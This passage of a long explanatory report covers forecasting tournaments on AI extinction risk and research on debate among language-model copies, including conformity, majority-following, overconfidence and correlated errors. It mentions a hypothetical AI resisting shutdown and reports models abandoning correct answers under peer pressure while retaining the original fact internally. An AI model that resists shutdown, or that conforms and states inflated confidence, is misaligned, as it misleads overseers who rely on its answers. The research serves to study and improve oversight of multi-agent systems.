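|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 25% | 25% | 30% | 23.33% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Gap, in points | | 24.9 | 29 | 23.24 |

Their odds of a yes are 1 to 3 and 1 to 99. The geometric mean is about 1 to 17, a probability of 5.5%, so the expected gap is 0.055 × 29 + 0.945 × 23.24, or about 23.6 points. A yes would make the sceptic ten times as worried, but it would widen the gap because the concerned person would also become more worried. All of the expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which nothing alarming happens and the concerned person becomes slightly less worried.

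The expected gap can be smaller than today's only because the two disagree about how likely a yes is. If they gave it the same probability, each person's average future credence would equal their present one, so the expected gap could not shrink. Opponents who expect the same near future therefore have no cruxes that they can expect to bring them together. In the tournament, the two sides had often agreed about near-term developments in AI.

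Other popular candidates did worse, and six had no value for the median person on either side, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. Better questions may exist. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly experts, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. In a comparison by eight forecasters, the ones of these due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from public forecasting sites, but the best was worth only 3.55% of the maximum.

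The estimates are also noisy. Participants had about ten minutes for most questions, and the researchers asked the METR question twice with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median probability of a yes was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the version that allowed an hour.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the original tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports accuracy on these questions, not calibration. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

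Both sides underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probabilities each side had assigned to AI's actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
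| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same rapid progress in language models lay behind all four surprises, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four. Had they been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The experts lost their advantage on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

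The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Pooling improves accuracy only when forecasters differ, so although the participants learned little from four months of argument, their remaining disagreement was useful to anyone who combined their forecasts. But the median did not beat a simple formula that extended existing trends, and individuals beat neither that formula nor one that assumed no change.

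Pooling is harder to justify for the long-run risk. The final medians of the 2023 groups were 20% and 0.12%. Averaging them gives about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. Anyone combining the forecasts would have to choose between results that differ by a factor of six, with no settled cases to show which rule is better.

Unlike the two sides on capital punishment, these forecasters had a record to check, but an observer cannot use it to pick a side, because the institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of any long-run risk. Superforecasters' larger error on AI is some reason to doubt their low estimates, but a person can underestimate how quickly machines will learn mathematics and still be right about whether machines will kill everyone.

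### Explaining the lack of convergence

Aumann's theorem rules out this outcome for ideal reasoners, so at least one of its conditions failed. Ignorance of the arguments cannot explain the 2023 result, because the sceptics spent 80 hours on the subject and could state the other side's case. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned, so ignorance may still explain some scepticism in other groups.

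Rosenberg and colleagues put more weight on differences in worldview. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others, and they were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. One reader objected that this willingness reflects a difference in worldview only if they trust such arguments on other subjects too, since otherwise they may just be making an exception for an idea they like. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because precedent supports the other side.

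Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave similar chances of AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, with sceptics at 30% and the concerned at 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI on a popular podcast, likewise found that people differed mainly in their predictions and ideas of cause and effect, not in their morals.

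People with different background beliefs can also read the same news differently, as in the Bayesian accounts of polarization. If they hear that an AI system resisted being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that only technically counts as resistance.

The evidence for distrust is mixed. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, whereas the sceptics' median would not move. The sceptics' lack of response may not reflect distrust, because a sceptic at 0.1% has little reason to react when more worried people become less worried. Asking how sceptics would respond if those researchers became more alarmed would be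 a fairer test. The concerned group did give superforecasters some weight, since their median would be 28% if the median superforecaster came to put the probability of extinction at 5% or more, and about 17% otherwise.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that the disagreement persisted because people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In the tournament, the forecasters most worried about AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. This pattern fits that explanation, but it could also appear if these forecasters sincerely believed the danger would come late and talked mostly to people who agreed.

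Weak evidence and different starting points are enough to explain most of the result. If the best question anyone could find would close only 5% of the gap, eight weeks of discussion could hardly have closed much more unless one side had made a plain mistake in reasoning. One side may have made such a mistake without the other managing to show it. It is also not unusual for opponents in such projects to remain unconvinced. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

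The researchers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so the results are weak evidence of how people with moderate views would respond. The wording of the question may also have affected the answers. One reader thought the definition of catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the cases in which AI takes over, since an AI might seize power and leave many people alive. But the two groups still differed widely when asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, to which the median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. People also find it hard to state very small probabilities. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages, though a member of the institute's staff expected a weaker effect on the forecasters.

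Most of the 2023 questions resolve in 2030, which will show whose near-term forecasts were more accurate. The forecasts for 2100 may never be tested decisively. If the century ends without a catastrophe, that outcome will favour a forecast of 0.12% over one of 20% by odds of only 1.25 to 1.

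## Copies of one language model that exchange answers

Copies of a language model that answer test questions together usually agree after two or three rounds, whereas the forecasters argued for months and hardly changed their minds. The copies' agreement is useful to an overseer only if they are more likely to be right when they agree. Voting or a second attempt might also achieve the same accuracy without any exchange.

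### The procedure and its early results

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard form of multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Their answers can differ because the model generates text partly at random. Each copy then receives the others' answers, with a request to use them as advice and update its own. This step can repeat for several rounds, and a vote settles any disagreement that remains.

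In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly answered that there were 595 gems in total, and another got 225 by trial and error. After reading the correct solution, the second copy worked out the number of rubies but made a new mistake and answered 560. In the next round, it wrote that it agreed with 595, without redoing the sum.

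Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of the 2023 version of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. On arithmetic, a single copy was right 67% of the time, a vote 69%, and a debate 82%. On school mathematics, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but the difference between vote and debate was within the margins of error. In some debates, all the copies started with wrong answers and ended with the right one, which is impossible with a vote. When the copies wrote biographies of computer scientists, they tended to disagree about doubtful facts and leave them out, and accuracy rose from 66% to 74%.

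Du and colleagues reported that copies of a language model that debated a question almost always converged on a single, more accurate answer. This suggested that copies could check each other's reasoning. The copies also tended to agree with each other readily, perhaps because of how developers train them on human feedback. Prompts that made them slower to accept each other's answers led to longer debates and better final answers. The study measured accuracy but did not measure calibration.

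In a debate, the copies produce several answers to vote on, get a second attempt at the question, and see each other's replies. Only seeing the replies is specific to debate, so later researchers compared debate with plain voting and with copies that revise their answers alone.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested two open models from 2024 on seven sets of questions, using teams of five copies of the same model. The table gives average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' replies.

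| Model | Single copy | Vote without exchange | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Qwen's overall loss of accuracy after two rounds of debate came entirely from the arithmetic questions. A vote without debate was right on 99% of them, while a vote after two rounds was right on 76%, and after five rounds on 67%. On the other six sets, Qwen scored 73.4% with two rounds of debate and 73.2% with a plain vote. Llama still did worse on those six sets after debating. The larger Qwen2.5-32B, which the researchers tested on two of the sets, scored about the same with or without debate. Most of a debating team's advantage over a single copy therefore comes from the vote.

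### Why exchanging answers may not improve them

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The copy answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. When it reads the team's answers, including its own, it adds a ball of the matching colour for each one. Suppose the urn holds A balls, a share p of them in the colour of the right answer, and the copy reads n answers, of which c are right. The new share is

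p′ = (pA + c) / (A + n).

If the copies are equally likely to be right, then on average c = pn, and the expected new share is

E[p′] = (pA + pn) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. If a copy's urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for wrong ones, the copy has a 60% chance of answering correctly. Each answer it reads adds a matching ball, so three right answers raise its chance to 75% and three wrong ones lower it to 37.5%. Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, but the average chance of a correct answer over many debates stays at 60%.

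If three agents answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote does better than any one of them and is right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). Suppose each agent then replaces its answer with that of a randomly chosen peer. This is cruder than adding balls to an urn, but it also leaves each agent's accuracy at 60%.

| | Before copying | After one round | After two rounds | Eventually |
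|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent is right | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The majority is right | 64.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60% |
| All three agree | 28% | 46% | 59.5% | 100% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 77% | 70% | 67% | 60% |

As the copies adopt one another's answers, voting gradually loses its advantage, because the three answers become one answer repeated. Agreement also becomes more common and less informative, so an overseer who still treats the answers as independent will be overconfident.

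### When exchange can change the average

The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. If one agent is better than its peers, exchanging answers will make its answers worse and theirs better. Choi and colleagues extend the model to teams whose agents differ in ability and show that the expected value of a measure of the whole group's belief still stays the same from round to round.

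A more important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore reasons. Suppose each of the three agents compares its answer with one peer's and, when the two differ, ends up with the right one with probability s. Both are right 36% of the time and they differ 48% of the time, so each agent's accuracy becomes 0.36 + 0.48s. If s is 0.5, accuracy stays at 60%. If s is 0.4, it falls to 55.2%, and if s is 0.7, it rises to 69.6%, which is better than the vote. So debate helps if right arguments persuade the model more often than wrong ones, and the theorem can't be used to determine whether they do.

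Agents that exchange only answers could still benefit from the exchange if they used a better rule for combining the answers. In the urn model, as in averaging credences, agreement never counts as extra evidence, whereas it would if the agents multiplied their odds.

If every agent adopts the majority answer, each agent's accuracy in the example rises from 60% to 64.8%, but the team's answer stays the same. Choi and colleagues tried two rules of this kind on Qwen. In one, a copy kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority, and in the other it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, these rules raised the team's accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2% and 75.8%, below the 76.9% from a plain vote. The team reached 82.9% when the researchers locked in every right answer as soon as it appeared. No real system could do this, because it would have to know which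 answers were right.

The experiments only partly fit the theory. Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of individual copies as roughly constant across rounds, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. On arithmetic, the team's vote was 67% accurate after five rounds of debate, compared with 81% for a single copy. Copying alone does not explain this result, because the kind of copying in the example lowers a vote's accuracy only to that of a single agent.

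### Ten copies and two controls

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether reading other copies' replies improves a second attempt. Each team had ten copies of one model, which was Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, or the newer Ministral-3-8B. The teams answered GSM-Hard, school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other combination of model and test used 100 questions. The researchers ran each combination three times.

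All teams worked for three rounds and then voted. In a debate, each copy saw the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine copies before revising its own answer. In the self-correction control, each copy received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In the other control, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems.

| Test | Model | Single first answer | Debate | Irrelevant text | Self-correction |
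|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six cases. The difference between debate and the better control was statistically significant for Qwen and Ministral on both tests, but not for Llama. In the first two columns of results, Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard more than doubled with debate, but copies that never communicated did slightly better. The first prompt asked for no more than four lines, so revising probably helped by giving the copies more room to work. On MMLU-Hard, a single copy of Qwen with room to check its work scored 66.7% using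 619 tokens, while the debating team scored 60.7% using 17,401 tokens.

Ministral's results on GSM-Hard were the worst. A copy with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' replies. In 56 of the 100 cases where self-correction succeeded and debate failed, most of the copies had been right before they read each other's replies.

The debates between copies of Qwen on MMLU-Hard look more like the copying example. When each copy read two others, on average 82% of the team ended with the same answer, and the team was right 60.7% of the time. When each copy read all nine others, agreement rose to 90%, but accuracy stayed at 60.7%. The added agreement therefore didn't indicate higher accuracy, whether the copies followed the majority or were persuaded by its reasons.

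Debate sometimes appears to fail because replies are cut off before they state an answer. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited replies to 350 tokens on MMLU-Hard, 82% of Ministral's replies were cut off this way by the last round of debate, and the team scored 41%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the team scored 62%, and debate trailed self-correction by 3 points instead of 26. Choi and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, so truncation may have contributed to their results too.

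### What happened to the copies' confidence

Bertalanič and Fortuna also asked each copy for its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows individual copies' overconfidence in points. The last three columns show the difference in average confidence between copies that were right and those that were wrong, a rough measure of discrimination.

| Test | Model | Overconfidence, self-correction | Overconfidence, debate | Right minus wrong, self-correction | Right minus wrong, debate | Right minus wrong, irrelevant text |
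|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen | 43.7 | 41.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral | 60.6 | 83.7 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama | 56.0 | 52.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen | 31.3 | 35.2 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral | 34.7 | 39.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama | 43.4 | 40.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

After debating GSM-Hard problems, the Ministral copies stated an average confidence of 98.1 and were right 14.4% of the time. After self-correction, they stated 97.9 and were right 37.3% of the time. Debate therefore made them wrong more often than self-correction did, while their stated confidence was almost the same. Their vote after debate was right slightly more often, at 20.7%, as a vote can be when the wrong answers are scattered.

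Overconfidence was larger after debate than after self-correction in three of the six cases and smaller in the other three, so this experiment does not show that debate generally makes copies more overconfident. Discrimination fell in all six cases, meaning that the confidence of right and wrong copies differed less. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to conformity, but reading irrelevant text shrank the difference about as much, so the additional text alone may be the cause. The measure also had little room to vary, since between 79% and 96% of each model's first-round confidence scores were exactly 100.

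In other experiments confidence did rise, and it rose more when the answer was wrong. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks with teams of open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. Most teams mixed different models, so the results are not only about copies. Between the first and last rounds, average confidence rose by 10.49 points to 89.3 in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.54 points to 93.1 in those that ended with a right one. The difference in confidence between wrong and right debates therefore fell from about nine points to four, perhaps partly because the less confident teams had further to rise on a scale that stops at 100.

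Initial agreement among the agents was a better guide to whether the final answer was right. The answer was right 82% of the time when the debate ended after one round because all the agents had independently given the same answer, compared with 46% when the debate needed more rounds. A system that reports only the agents' final confidence does not show its overseer this difference.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, found that confidence changed little after discussion. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat, instructed to act as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, judged whether a given text supported a claim. They gave a verdict, read each other's arguments and gave another. Their second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of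 the time, compared with 63% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. Most second-round arguments were close in meaning to what the copies had already written, which is unsurprising because they had the same training and read the same text.

### Evidence that exchange can help

In Ji's experiment, discrimination improved slightly. The AUROC of the copies' confidence rose from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second, which is still not far above chance. On one set of claims, copies that could see the earlier discussion were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% when the researcher hid it. The model was the same in both cases, so this is some evidence that the content of a discussion can be useful.

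Pitre and colleagues found the largest gains. In their experiments, debate turned a wrong initial majority into a right final answer in 20.7% of cases and a right majority into a wrong answer in only 3.6%. This raised the share of right answers from 38.7% for the initial majorities to 55.8% for the final answers. Corrections outnumbered new errors on five of the six sets of questions. On the sixth, which covered ethical judgements, debate corrected errors in 3% of cases and introduced them in 12%.

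These figures do not show how much the agents gained from each other, because there was no control in which they revised alone. Some teams could also look things up. On medical questions, where the most corrections occurred, agents could consult textbooks and often gave no definite answer at first. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, access to evidence reduced the share of wrong answers from 75% to 36%, while enlarging the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Evidence would matter more than extra agents for the same reason that people in the coin example gain nothing by pooling tosses they have all seen.

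Bertalanič and Fortuna found a case where debate did better than both voting and self-correction. They tested Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, on 100 questions each from MMLU-Hard and GSM-Hard. On MMLU-Hard, ten copies were right 86% of the time when they voted without exchanging answers, 87% after self-correction and 90% after debate. In the first exchange, 3.3% of the copies changed from a wrong answer to a right one and 0.6% changed from a right answer to a wrong one. On GSM-Hard, debate was slightly worse than self-correction, at 72.0% against 73.6%. Differences of a few questions in 100 could be chance, but Qwen3-8B changed right answers to wrong ones much less often than Ministral did.

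### Larger and newer models

Bertalanič and Fortuna also repeated the GSM-Hard experiment with Qwen2.5-32B. It scored 58.6% after debate and 63.0% after self-correction, a wider gap than with the 7-billion-parameter version. They report that 95.4% of the larger model's copies conformed to their peers' most common answer, up from 73.4% for the smaller one. This figure seems to include copies that would have given the same answer anyway, which would overstate conformity. The level of agreement is a better measure. On average, 96.5% of the copies agreed after debate and 79.3% after self-correction, even though the debating teams were less accurate. Debate was therefore still harmful at 32 billion parameters, although this result comes from one older model on one test.

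Evidence on newer commercial models is more limited. Ji's panel of GPT-5.5 Chat copies scored between 4.4 points lower and 8.5 points higher than a single judge, depending on the set of claims. The single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the comparison shows little about what debate adds. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a model that reasons at length, the panel's 8.5-point lead became a 1.3-point deficit.

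Newer models may also fail in the opposite way, by hardly changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two open models discuss 50 opinion questions. In teams of three copies of one GPT-5.6 model, 96% of replies expressed strong agreement with the previous message when the instructions were friendly, and 14% when they were hostile. Yet the copies' final answers differed from their first in only about 4% of cases. Across all teams, including those that mixed models, 92% to 97% of final answers matched the initial ones.

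Opinion questions have no right answer, so the experiment could not measure accuracy or calibration. The same models might also change their answers more readily on arithmetic problems. The experiment does show that a designer can make copies sound more or less agreeable by changing the tone of a prompt, with little effect on their answers. To find out whether copies agree, an overseer should compare their answers before and after the exchange rather than rely on how warmly they endorse each other.

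## Agents that follow the majority, and what their agreement is worth

Language models can reach full agreement even when no answer is better than another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026) that groups of up to about 1,000 agents settled on one of two meaningless options without being told to agree.

The three researchers first reported the experiment, which used ten models from 2023 and 2024, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). Each group consisted of copies of one model and started evenly split between two opinions, named with arbitrary letters such as k and z. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Agents had no memory and did not see their own previous choice. In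 groups of 50, after about ten updates per agent, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo had reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku had not reached it in any.

### The majority force

Let m be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. For nearly every model, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed a formula that physicists use for magnets:

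P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

The number β is the majority force. When it is 0, the agent ignores the others and chooses at random. If 60% of the group supports the first opinion, an agent with a β of 1 chooses it 60% of the time, and one with a β of 3 chooses it 77% of the time. Small majorities therefore tend to grow when β is above 1. When β is exactly 1, they change only by chance, much as they do among agents that copy a random peer.

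Unanimity requires a stronger force. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other opinion with probability about e^(−2β), which is 1.8% if β is 2. That leaves about one dissenter at any time in a group of 50, and about 18 in a group of 1,000. To reach full agreement quickly, a group of N agents needs a β of at least about ½ ln N, which is 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew, though the models could still count the opinions on a long list. Each model therefore had a critical group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

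Neither letter was better, so a unanimous vote of 1,000 agents was not evidence in favor of the letter they chose. The final votes would look the same if the agents had each found the right answer independently. De Marzo told PsyPost that the set-up was deliberately minimal, with no memory, no stakes and no correct answer (Dolan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*). Agents that prefer one option, or know which is right, might resist the majority.

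### When agents have a preference or know the answer

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions. They added a bias h towards one opinion, so an agent's choice depends on β(m + h) instead of βm. A strong majority can then keep a group on a side its members would otherwise reject. Suppose β is 2 and an agent facing an evenly split group picks opinion A 69% of the time. If almost everyone starts with B, the formula implies that about 94% of the group can keep supporting B for a long time.

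On some questions, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents kept the opinion of a large starting majority even when it went against the model's own preference. From an even split, they always came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but when 90% started with "biological sex classification", nearly all groups ended there. On energy, they chose renewables over fossil fuels from any starting point. The researchers estimated that a majority against the model's own preference could last on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma and about 30% for ChatGPT. In one run, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined 50 ordinary ones and reversed the group's view, which stayed reversed after they left. The paper warns about small numbers of adversarial agents, but the 35 in this run made up about 41% of the combined group.

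Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, used questions with a right answer because opinions cannot be scored for accuracy. They adapted Solomon Asch's psychology experiments of the 1950s, in which people sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone before them had. Models that can read images compared lines, colours or numbers of dots after seeing up to ten wrong answers from supposed participants. The models were almost always right when they answered alone, but after seeing ten wrong answers, some gave the wrong option a probability close to 1. In such experiments, people's error rate usually levels off at 30% to 40% after three or four wrong answers.

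The researchers measured conformity by the probability that the model assigned to the wrong letter, so these results also concern token confidence. A model that was nearly certain of the right option could become nearly certain of the wrong one after seeing others' answers. A model's confidence in the right answer did not consistently predict whether it would resist, but harder questions reliably produced more conformity.

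Some of this conformity could be sensible use of evidence. Models conformed more to "scientists" and less to "kids", and much less when as few as a fifth of the listed answers were right. But they also conformed more when told they shared the other participants' nationality, which has no bearing on who sees colours better.

Conformity depends heavily on the set-up. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a text version of Asch's line-length test produced practically no conformity in any model when the prompt did not name the experiment. Llama 3.1 8B gave no wrong answers in 120 trials. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B began to conform, sometimes stating the correct length before giving the group's answer instead. Some apparent conformity may therefore be a model reproducing the known result of a famous experiment.

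### Whether agents that give in were persuaded

Llama 3.1 8B gave in far more often in *Silent Dissent*, where three scripted peers made it abandon a correct answer on 90% of questions. The study looked in a model's activations for an intermediate fact that the model hadn't stated. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. If its peers insist on Rome and it agrees, the researchers can check whether "Spain" is still present in its activations when it answers.

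They counted how often the original fact was among the 100 tokens the activations pointed to most strongly, then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated fact. A score of 0 means the original fact appeared no more often than the unrelated one. They also repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden from it.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score of those that gave in, visible | Score of those that gave in, hidden |
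|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The agents could still work out the intermediate fact from the question when their first answer was hidden, so they were not just reading it back. Hiding the answer also changed how often they gave in, most of all for Qwen3.5-4B. A designer who leaves an agent's earlier answers out of its prompt may therefore get much more agreement from the same model.

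A fact can be present in a model's activations without affecting its answer, so the researchers strengthened it artificially. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated fact. It had no effect on the other two models. The evidence that agents went along without being persuaded is therefore strongest for the Qwen models. Even for these models, voting with the hidden answers was no more accurate than voting with the stated ones. When three copies of Qwen3.5-4B debated freely, the majority of their stated answers was right 76% of the time after one exchange, and the majority of the answers read from their activations was right 71% of the time.

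In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated conformity from persuasion without looking inside the model. Five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. On the roughly 1,000 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons. The researchers counted a change as conformity only if the copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers without reasons. If a copy changed its answer only after seeing reasons, the reasons are the likely cause.

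| What it took to change the answer | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

When copies reconsidered their answers without any contact with peers, they changed 37% of them. Of the answers they kept, they changed 29% when they saw what others had chosen. A study that counts every change as social influence would therefore greatly overstate that influence. The error would vary by model, since the share of answers changed on reconsideration alone ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

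Most of the net improvement in the table came from reconsidering alone. The changes that required reasons did slightly more harm than good. Over all the disputed questions, copies that saw reasons were still right more often than copies that reconsidered alone (45.9% versus 42.2%). But seeing reasons did not improve the majority vote, which was right on 77.35% of the full set of questions in both conditions.

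A system could in principle block harmful changes of answer and keep the helpful ones. Hu (2026) points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that abandoning an answer is harmful exactly when that answer was right, so the filter would have to distinguish right first answers from wrong ones. Across six families of open models, the best available signals of a model's own correctness had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89. Hu estimates that preventing groups from settling on shared mistakes would require an AUROC of about 0.96.

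Without such a filter, the final consensus depended mainly on the agents' initial answers. On questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right ended with the right answer in 71% to 100% of cases. Groups that started mostly wrong did so in at most 32%. Increasing the number of agents from 6 to 24 made no difference, because the extra agents tended to start with the same mistake.

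### How often different models make the same mistakes

Agents can share mistakes without ever communicating. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random errors. In a separate set of 349 models and questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and co-authors reached the same conclusion in 2025 with a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

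Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test.

Two models that often choose the same wrong answer may still fail on different questions most of the time. Researchers therefore measure the correlation ρ between the models' errors to see how much a second opinion adds. ρ is 0 if one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both always fail on the same questions.

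Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models make the same errors when judging which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average, and their errors correlated at 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Differences in how hard weaker models found the questions did not explain the pattern. Leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models.

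### The effective number of independent opinions

The correlation between errors determines how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If each vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. When every pair of votes correlates at ρ, the variance of the average is v[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number by asking how many independent votes would have an average with the same variance:

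n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

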